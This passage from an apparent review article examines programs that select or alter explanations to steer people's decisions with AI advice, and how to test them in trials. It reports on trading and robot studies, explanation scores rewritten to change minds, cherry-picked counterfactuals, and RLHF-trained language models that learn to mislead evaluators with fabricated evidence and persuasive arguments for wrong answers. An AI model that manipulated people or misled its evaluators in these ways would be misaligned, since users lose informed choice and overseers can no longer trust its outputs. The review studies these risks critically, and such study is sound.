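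In a first experiment without X-Selector, 242 people finished the game, about 30 in each of eight groups. Four groups traded in a period when the forecast was right 75% of the time. The other four traded in a period when it was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three outcomes. In each period, one group had no AI help, one saw the forecast alone, one saw the forecast with all nine explanations, and one saw the forecast with explanations for only its most likely outcome.

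When the forecast was accurate, players who saw only the explanations for the most likely outcome did better than players who saw all nine explanations. Those who saw all nine did slightly worse than players who saw the forecast alone. When the forecast was poor, the players who saw all nine did best. Fukuchi and Yamada think the one-sided explanations pushed people to follow the forecast, while the full set weakened that push. That makes sense, but prices also moved differently in the two periods, so the forecast's accuracy may not fully explain the results.

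In the second experiment, 39 people used X-Selector in the accurate period and 35 in the poor one. In the accurate period, they followed the trading program's recommendations more closely than the earlier groups had and generally earned more, although they trailed the group shown one-sided explanations until day 16. In the poor period, they followed the recommendations no more closely than the earlier groups had. They earned about as much as people shown one-sided explanations and less than people shown all nine explanations.

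X-Selector varied the explanations it showed to adjust how much players bought or sold. When the price dropped steeply around day 16, it showed explanations for "little change" as well as for a fall, perhaps because this combination led players to sell more. To get players to buy a moderate number of shares, it sometimes showed the heatmap for a rise without the sentences.

The comparison groups all came from the first experiment. Fukuchi and Yamada did not randomly assign players to X-Selector or to one of the other displays, and they report no significance tests. X-Selector also had information that the other groups lacked, because the trading program sometimes recommended buying when the forecast pointed to little change or a fall. Simply showing players the recommended order might have worked as well or better. The formula allows for this, but Fukuchi and Yamada kept the order hidden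 to preserve players' autonomy.

As with Ardent, even perfect persuasion would only make people as good as the AI behind it, so they can beat the AI only by resisting its bad recommendations. Players in the poor period did seem to ignore the guidance, but how closely they followed it had almost no correlation with their final wealth (0.05).

### Steering with a robot's emphasis

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot*, tried the same idea with a small robot that read all the explanations aloud. The program chose which ones the robot would stress by raising its voice, swinging an arm and lighting up its eyes. Players started with 1 million yen and traded for 45 days:

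| What the robot stressed | Average profit (yen) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,900 | 39,200 |
| Explanations for the likeliest outcome | 8,700 | 32,300 |
| A random choice, weighted by the forecast | 15,200 | 28,200 |
| Whatever would steer players towards a learned trading program's orders | 11,400 | 34,500 |
| Whatever would steer players towards orders based on the next day's actual price | 26,300 | 43,400 |

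The learned trading program would have earned 90,000 yen by itself, but players whom the robot steered towards the program's orders earned less than players who heard random emphasis. Players steered towards orders that were always right seemed to do much better. Profits varied so much that neither result is clear, with a standard error of about 5,700 yen for the first difference and 6,700 yen for the second. The random group again came from an earlier experiment.

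In a follow-up, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, sorted the 51 players steered by the learned program into four groups according to how they traded:

- Sixteen followed the recommendations closely and earned the most.
- Ten traded cautiously, following them only in part, and came second.
- Fourteen followed them too slowly when the program recommended selling fast, and lost money as a result.
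- Eleven earned the least. In the first half of the game, they tended to do the opposite of what the program recommended.

Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the robot kept stressing the same point whenever a player disagreed with the program. Players may have felt it was pushing them, and stopped trusting it after a bad recommendation. This is plausible, but an algorithm set to find four groups will always find four, and some people might have traded against the recommendations even without the robot. Running the same analysis on the players who heard random emphasis would help settle this.

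They also count the variety of behaviour as evidence that the steering left people free to choose. To improve the poor results, they suggest steering slow players more strongly and those who resist more weakly. That might prevent a backlash, but it would also make the steering hardest to notice for the people most likely to object to it.

### Altering the explanation itself

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed the content of the explanations, which X-Selector and the robot left alone. Participants used an AI's answer and feature scores to help with one of four tasks: judging whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic.

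Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task and trained a user model on those decisions. The user model predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. A program then searched for the feature scores that, according to the user model, were most likely to produce a target decision. The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI model. The scores only had to add up to a total that supported the AI's answer.

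In the helpful version, the target was a judgement that combined the AI's answer with a person's independent one. This combined judgement was generally more accurate than either answer alone. When it disagreed with the AI, the program looked for scores that appeared to support the AI's answer but would lead people to reject it.

In three of the four tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the altered scores than with two standard kinds of feature score. The exception was toxic text, where people with ordinary scores were already right more than 80% of the time. But when Li and Yin used the same approach to steer people towards unfair decisions, people's decisions became less fair. In both versions, people's ratings of the altered scores, including for usefulness and transparency, did not differ significantly from ratings of genuine scores.

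This is weaker evidence than it sounds that people can't detect altered explanations, because each participant saw only one kind of score and the survey asked for ratings without asking whether anything seemed wrong. But people at work would usually have nothing to compare the scores with either. Li and Yin didn't test the honest alternative of showing people the combined judgement. If that worked as well, there would be no reason to alter the scores.

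### Whether steering leaves people free

Fukuchi and Yamada base their defence on libertarian paternalism, the idea that we may influence people towards better choices as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has promoted this idea. The argument has some merit, because every display influences people, even a blank one, and a designer has to pick one. It seems reasonable to pick the one that leads to better decisions.

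People can't knowingly refuse a recommendation if they don't know it exists. When a canteen puts fruit at eye level, diners can still see the cake. X-Selector's players saw neither the recommended order nor the explanations the program left out. Hiding the order was meant to protect their autonomy, but it seems more likely to have reduced it, because they couldn't compare the recommendation with their own judgement.

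A further objection to altered scores is that they no longer describe the AI. A loan officer might look at feature scores to check whether the AI relied on something irrelevant, such as an applicant's postcode. With Li and Yin's method, the officer would be checking numbers that a program had made up to change their mind. Even if the immediate decision improved, the officer would learn false things about how the AI works and might misjudge it later.

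A selector that only chooses among faithful explanations avoids this objection, since everything it shows is true of the AI. X-Selector only partly meets this condition. Its heatmaps came from the forecasting model, but the language model GPT-4V generated the sentences from the price chart, with an argument for each outcome. These arguments were about the market and did not describe how the forecasting model worked.

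### How true explanations can mislead

Choosing among faithful explanations is better than making up false ones, but it can still mislead people. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the invented example of Alice, whose bank rejects her loan application. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but so is the simpler explanation that she would have got it if she had been a man. The bank leaves that explanation out to hide its discrimination, even though it claims to prefer explanations that change as little as possible about the applicant.

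*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compared ten methods of producing counterfactual explanations for one rejected credit application. Nine produced an explanation, and the results varied so widely that a lender could include any feature in the explanation by switching methods. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such ambiguity gives a provider enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest.

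Alice's bank wants to hide something, whereas a hospital wants its doctors to get the diagnosis right. Goethals and colleagues accept that having several explanations can help when the provider and the user share a goal. But they doubt that unregulated providers should have the power to decide which explanations people see, even if the providers mean well.

Good intentions also don't prevent a statistical problem. Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia, and the doctor thinks the suggestion has a 50% chance of being right. The program has three similar past X-rays, and each has a 70% chance of supporting the correct answer, independently of the others. If the program picks one at random and that X-ray shows pneumonia, the doctor should become 70% sure that the suggestion is right.

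Now suppose the program is designed to get the doctor to agree, so it shows a pneumonia case whenever it has at least one. This happens 97% of the time if the AI is right (1 − 0.3³) and 66% of the time if it is wrong (1 − 0.7³). Seeing the same X-ray should then make the doctor only 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.66) = 60% sure that the AI is right. With ten past X-rays to choose from, the figure is 51%, so the X-ray is almost worthless as evidence. Every X-ray shown is genuine, but a doctor who doesn't know how the program chose it will be too confident.

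Even a true explanation can be a problem if the program picked it because of the answer it supports. A program avoids this if it always shows the most similar X-ray when the AI is unsure, whichever diagnosis that X-ray supports. Ardent orders explanations by how persuasive they are expected to be, but its users can view the rest before answering.

Telling people how the program chooses explanations would let them take the steering into account, and would make their consent meaningful. None of these experiments compared people who knew about the steering with people who didn't, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain once people knew.

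This kind of selection is hard for outside auditors to detect. In a test by Hinns and colleagues on census data, a provider claimed to choose the explanations that changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with full access to the stated method found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, and only eight suspicious cases in the first 100. When the auditor didn't know the program's random settings, ordinary variation between runs could hide the selection completely.

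Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method and the selection rule in advance, in a form that others can reproduce. For a selector that keeps learning, this would mean saving every version of it, along with the explanations it considered for each case and the one it showed.

### Language models trained on human approval

A selector can only choose from the explanations it has, but a language model can write any argument, so it has much more room to mislead people if it is rewarded for their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves training a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then training a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores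 highly.

In one task, the language model answered a question about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, it wrote computer programs. The reward there was passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program:

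| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely changed. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. People spent at least as long checking as before, so the rise wasn't due to quicker checking. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

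This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage that the question was about. The language model saw only the beginning of it, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could learn little except how to sound correct.

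Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. The missing text may not be the whole explanation, because that pattern also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

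Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real human judges can't check everything either. That is true of many workplaces, but the paper hadn't mentioned the limit, and the size of the effect probably depends on it. Chandna and colleagues still accept that the general risk is real.

The risk is greatest when a selector is rewarded for agreement and has few signs of whether the AI is right, because it can then learn only to persuade. A selector that has good signs of whether the AI is right, and is rewarded for correct decisions, can increase its reward by helping people.

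Other recent work suggests that the risk is real. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when training on people's preferences makes a model more likely to agree with them uncritically. In *When AI Persuades*, a study of more than 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones.

### Warning signs that a builder can measure

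Satisfaction surveys won't reveal a problem, as the unchanged ratings in Li and Yin's experiments show. Builders need to look at what people do, above all whether they accept more and more wrong advice.

Overall accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose a hospital's AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right 80% of the time. Over a few months with a selector, people go from accepting 80% of its right answers to accepting 90%, and from accepting 40% of its wrong answers to accepting 60%. Their accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, so the selector seems to be working. But they now catch only 40% of the AI's mistakes, down from 60%. If the AI's accuracy later falls to 60%, perhaps because the hospital buys a new scanner, people will be right 70% of the time, compared with 72% under their old habits.

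A builder can notice this only by tracking wrong advice separately, using cases with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the builder needs about 95 decisions with wrong advice before the change and 95 after it. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, that means about 475 decisions overall in each period, and more if a few people make most of them.

The builder can also test the selector without new users by running it twice on old cases, first with the AI's answer as the target and then with the opposite answer. If the user model predicts that the selector could persuade people of either answer almost equally well, the selector's choice of explanation is very weak evidence of which answer is right.

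Builders can also calculate the correlation between the program's recommendations and each person's decisions, without knowing the correct answers. A cluster of people with negative correlations, like the eleven traders, suggests that the steering is backfiring.

It is also a bad sign if people pay less attention to the case itself. The eye-tracking results in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* suggest that explanations replaced people's own checks of the shift plan. Without an eye tracker, a hospital could record how often doctors open the full scan before they decide, and whether this drops as the selector learns.

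Finally, a builder can tell a random half of the users exactly how the program chooses its explanations. If those users no longer benefit from the program, the benefit depended on users not knowing how the explanations were chosen.

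## Testing a selector against the best fixed explanation

A hospital whose selector shows none of these warning signs still doesn't know whether doctors would decide just as well with the same good type of display for every patient. To find out, it needs a randomised trial, in which a program randomly assigns each doctor to one of several groups, called arms, and each arm gets a different kind of help.

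### The arms of a fair trial

The test needs more than two arms, because people with a selector can do well for reasons unrelated to its choices. The table extends the earlier invented example, where the program shows highlights when the AI is confident and a list of alternatives when it is unsure. A common selector follows the same rule for everyone, while a personal selector also adapts to each user.

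| Arm | Correct decisions | What the arm helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.0% | Whether the AI's help is any use |
| AI alone | 75.0% | Whether the person adds anything |
| AI's answer without an explanation | 73.0% | Whether explanations add anything to the answer |
| Every explanation, every time | 74.5% | Whether leaving some out is better |
| Random choice | 75.3% | Whether variety alone explains the gain |
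| Best fixed explanation (alternatives) | 76.0% | Whether one display would do as well |
| Common selector | 79.6% | Whether fitting the display to the case helps |
| Personal selector | 80.2% | Whether fitting it to the person helps as well |

The AI-alone arm needs no participants, since the designer can run the AI on the same cases. The designer can also combine the answers from the people-alone arm with the AI's afterwards, which gives a further comparison without recruiting anyone else. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the review experiments that tested the confidence rule, and reports that combining independent human and AI judgments makes decisions more accurate. If a simple combination matches the selector, the hospital may not need to show anyone an explanation.

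The random arm should show each display as often as the selector does, so that the selector can't outperform it just by showing bad displays less often. Here, that means showing highlights 60% of the time and alternatives 40%.

The best fixed explanation is the hardest arm of the trial to set up, because the designer has to choose it before the trial starts. A poor choice makes the selector look better than it is. The fairest method is to choose the fixed explanation using the same data that trained the selector, and to test two fixed explanations if the data don't show which is better.

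### Splitting the gain

In the example, people with the personal selector do 7.2 points better than people who see only the AI's answer. The other arms show where this gain comes from:

total gain = (best fixed − answer only) + (common selector − best fixed) + (personal selector − common selector)

7.2 = 3.0 + 3.6 + 0.6

The best fixed explanation adds 3.0 points, which Guo and colleagues call its behavioural value. Fitting the display to the case adds another 3.6, and fitting it to the person adds 0.6. Researchers who compared only the answer-only and personal arms would find the whole 7.2-point gain and might credit all of it to personalisation.

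The split matters because the three parts have different requirements. A pilot can find a good default, but fitting the case requires a signal that tells cases apart, and fitting the person requires data about every new user. Some people may just need a different default, so a thorough trial could include an arm that picks the best display for each person and shows it for every case.

### How many people the trial needs

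The main comparison is between the common selector at 79.6% and the best fixed explanation at 76.0%. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each arm:

decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With accuracies of 0.796 and 0.760, the test needs about 2,090 decisions per arm.

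This assumes that the decisions are independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other because some people are better at the task. If each person makes m decisions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the designer has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The trial then needs about 7,200 decisions, or 144 people, in each arm.

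Asking each person for more decisions doesn't help much. With 200 decisions each, an arm still needs 114 people, and even with unlimited decisions it needs 104. But a higher correlation of 0.10 would raise the requirement to 246 people per arm, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot.

Detecting smaller gains takes far larger trials. The selector that misclassified a fifth of cases reached 77.9%, and detecting its 1.9-point advantage would take about 520 people per arm. Detecting the 0.6-point gain from fitting the person would take about 4,800.

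A study could use far fewer people if each person used both displays, each for half the time, because differences in skill between people would cancel out. If everyone benefits about equally, the main comparison would need 80 people instead of 288. But in the alien puzzles, people who had seen a mixture of displays treated wrong advice differently afterward. Having each person use both displays is therefore better suited to a pilot that compares fixed explanations than to the final test of a selector.

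The trial also needs many different cases. If everyone judges the same 50 cases, a few unusual ones can determine the result, however many people take part. Shu and colleagues, for example, used 678 texts.

Testing many fixed explanations and comparing the selector with whichever scores best can understate the selector's advantage. By the same arithmetic, if five explanations were equally good and each was shown to 144 people, the one that scored best would look about 1.1 points better than it really is. That would reduce the selector's measured advantage by almost a third of its true value of 3.6 points.

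A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the selector is useless. With 144 people per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points either way. If the selector finished 0.5 points ahead, the true difference could plausibly be from −2 to 3 points. That range excludes a gain of 3.6 points but not one of 2, so the designer should decide beforehand how small a gain would still be worth having.

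### How a large trial can still mislead

A selector that learns during use does worse at the start, so the result depends on which decisions the trial counts. Suppose a person's accuracy with the selector is 2 percentage points lower than with the best fixed explanation for the first 60 decisions, and 3.6 points higher after that. Someone who stops after 80 decisions gets slightly fewer right than with the fixed explanation. Over 1,000 decisions, the selector raises accuracy by 3.3 points on average.

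Bhatt and colleagues measured only the last ten decisions, which would give 3.6 points for both people. Feng and Boyd-Graber counted the whole session, which can make a good selector look useless if the session is short. A trial should report both figures and the number of decisions a typical user will make.

People also improve with practice and get worse as they tire, so the trial should compare arms at the same point in the session and put the cases in random order. Shu and colleagues also adjusted their results for how many decisions each person had already made. The adjustment removes changes that are the same in every arm, but not differences in how long people take to get used to each display.

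Excluding people after the trial starts can also bias the result. If a tedious display makes people careless, excluding the careless ones makes that display look better. In their first experiment, Buçinca and colleagues assigned 347 people to the three arms but analysed only the 316 who passed an attention check at the end and didn't rush.

Researchers often choose cases on which people's needs differ, because a selector makes little difference otherwise. This is reasonable for testing whether a program can learn, but it exaggerates the benefit in everyday work. In the invented example, the AI is unsure in 40% of cases. If it were unsure in only 10%, highlights would become the best fixed explanation, with 83.2% accuracy, and a perfect selector would reach 84.4%. The gain would fall from 3.6 points to 1.2, and detecting it would take about 1,000 people per arm. A trial with unusual cases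 should therefore report accuracy for each type of case, so that others can recalculate the gain for their own mix.

Cases with instant answers cause a similar problem, which Bhatt and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. The selector learns from instant feedback, but people also learn from it when to trust the AI. A doctor who waits months for an outcome gets neither benefit. A hospital can instead test the selector on old cases with known answers that it hides from the doctors. These should be a random sample of all cases, because those with confirmed diagnoses often already looked suspicious.

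### How the main studies compare

The table lists the main tests with real users. The arms are those that the researchers compared with their selector or trained program.

| Study | Participants | Reward | Comparison arms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | About 100 per arm | None (written rule) | People alone, AI alone, answer with confidence, fixed explanations | No significant gain over answer with confidence |
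| Feng and Boyd-Graber | 20 crowdworkers, 20 experts | Correct and early answers | AI alone, everything, random choice, Autopilot; answer only for crowdworkers | Highest score among human-AI teams, without significance tests |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 80 | Correct decisions | People alone, each fixed form of support, common selector | Gain on altered images; none over always showing the AI's answer on exam questions |
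| Chan and colleagues | 32 | Agreement with the AI | AI alone, random order, user's favourite | 83.4% against 76.1% for random order |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 316 and 964 | Correct decisions, later skill or both | Answer with explanation; also explanation alone and random choice in the second experiment | Gain in accuracy over these arms; no reliable gain in skill |
| Fukuchi and Yamada (X-Selector) | 74 | Orders close to a trading program's | No AI, forecast only, one-sided explanations, everything, all from an earlier experiment | Generally higher earnings with an accurate forecast, but not with a poor one |
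| Swaroop and colleagues | 526 | Accuracy, then speed | Fixed displays, random mix, the other group's rule | No significant gain overall |
| Shu and colleagues | 693 | Correct decisions by simulated people | Three other ways of training the explanation writer | 63.7% against 55.1% for the next best |
| Schmucker and colleagues | About 68,000 students | Second attempts and ability estimates | Random choice | Gain in all six courses |

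None of these studies includes every arm needed to separate the sources of the gain. Bhatt and colleagues come closest, but their arms were too small to detect modest gains.

The second experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had about 160 people per arm, but each made only 15 decisions with possible help. With a correlation of 0.05, detecting a difference of 3.6 points would have required about 237 people per arm. When planning their data collection, they calculated that they needed 139 people for 80% power. As they point out, that figure is for comparing two kinds of help, not for judging a learned selector.

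Their experiments also can't show whether part of the gain came from matching the selector to people's need for cognition, because everyone with a learned selector got the version for their own level. They didn't test the button as a fixed display either, although it was one of the selector's options.

### A tutoring system with a million students

Few researchers could recruit 4,800 people per arm to measure the benefit of fitting help to the person. The online tutoring system that Schmucker and colleagues studied had data from a million students. It belongs to the CK-12 Foundation, a US non-profit, and teaches six science courses to middle and high school students.

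Before a second attempt, a student might get a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer or the removal of a wrong answer. The system can also offer nothing. Most questions have three to seven of these options, all written by experts.

For several months in 2022 and 2023, the system picked the help at random, more than 23.8 million times. Schmucker and colleagues kept only the questions with at least 100 results for every option, which left 10,210 questions and 43,355 options.

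The experts' help varied widely in quality. On one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, 31% of students succeeded on their second attempt without help. A hint about the prefix "mono-" raised this to 69%, and a paragraph raised it to 77%. But another hint and a list of definitions lowered it to about 26%. Across the biology course, help improved second attempts by an average of 6.1 points, and many options did no better than giving no help.

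In the terms used here, the program that learned from these results is a common selector, because its help changes with the question but not with the student. Its reward weighted the second attempt at 0.4 and an estimate of the student's ability, based on the whole session, at 0.6.

The ability estimates were much noisier than the second attempts. For 70.5% of questions, the options differed significantly in their effect on second attempts, but they differed significantly in their effect on ability for only 11.0%. The program therefore used the combined reward only where the data showed a clear advantage, and otherwise chose the option that led to the best second attempts.

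In a live test with more than 166,000 practice sessions, the learned defaults beat random choice in every course. Second attempts improved by 4.0 to 9.8 points, and the share of sessions in which students reached ten correct answers rose by 1.1 to 4.3 points. But random choice is a weak standard, since it often gives students help that is useless according to the data. The test doesn't show how well students would have done with a good fixed type of help.

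In the recorded biology data, second attempts were right 55.1% of the time with random help, 61.5% when the help was always a paragraph, and 67.3% with the best option for each question. About half of the gain over random help came from using a good type of help every time, and the other half came from fitting the help to the question. This split is approximate because the random figure covers slightly more questions than the other two.

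Fitting the help to the student added almost nothing. For 1,753 questions, Schmucker and colleagues used a statistical model with 20 student characteristics to predict which students would do better with each help option than with the question's default. They then estimated what would happen if only those students got the alternative. Three options improved second attempts, one significantly improved ability, and none improved the combined reward or the share of completed sessions.

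One reason is that no single characteristic significantly changed the effect of more than 1.1% of the options on second attempts.

The study can't rule out small gains from personal choice. With about 900 students per option, as on the membrane question, even a simple comparison of two options can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. A 1-point gain on every question would be worth having in a system this large, and adding up the estimated gains across all questions would have been a more sensitive test for it. Schmucker and colleagues also didn't compare the common and personal selectors in live use.

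They conclude that the system would probably benefit more from better help than from a more complex way of choosing it. That seems right, given how many of the experts' hints had no effect.

### What the tutoring result means for explanations of AI advice

The tutoring study is a good reason to include a common selector in any trial of a personal one. Without one, researchers could easily mistake the benefit of fitting explanations to the case for a benefit of fitting them to the person. The study also suggests comparing each explanation with no explanation before training a selector.

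The tutoring study doesn't show that everyone needs the same explanations of AI advice. The tutor's help was meant to lead students to the right answer, whereas an AI's advice may be wrong. An argument for the AI's answer can help a doctor who distrusts good advice but harm one who accepts bad advice. The best display could therefore differ between people more often than the best hint does. The 20 student characteristics also included nothing comparable to trust in an AI or a tendency to accept wrong advice.

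The students in the data were also more alike than a random group, because they had all just got the same question wrong. Some of the help, such as the first letter of the answer, makes a question easier for almost anyone. Schmucker and colleagues also suggest that students' needs may differ more on questions that require deeper understanding.

The developers of a medical AI with thousands of users could run the same analysis on its explanations. They would need to vary the explanations at random, record how often each doctor had accepted wrong advice in the past, and add up the estimated gains from tailoring the choice of explanation to each doctor over all cases. They should also report the results separately for right and wrong advice, since an explanation that helps a doctor with one may hurt with the other.
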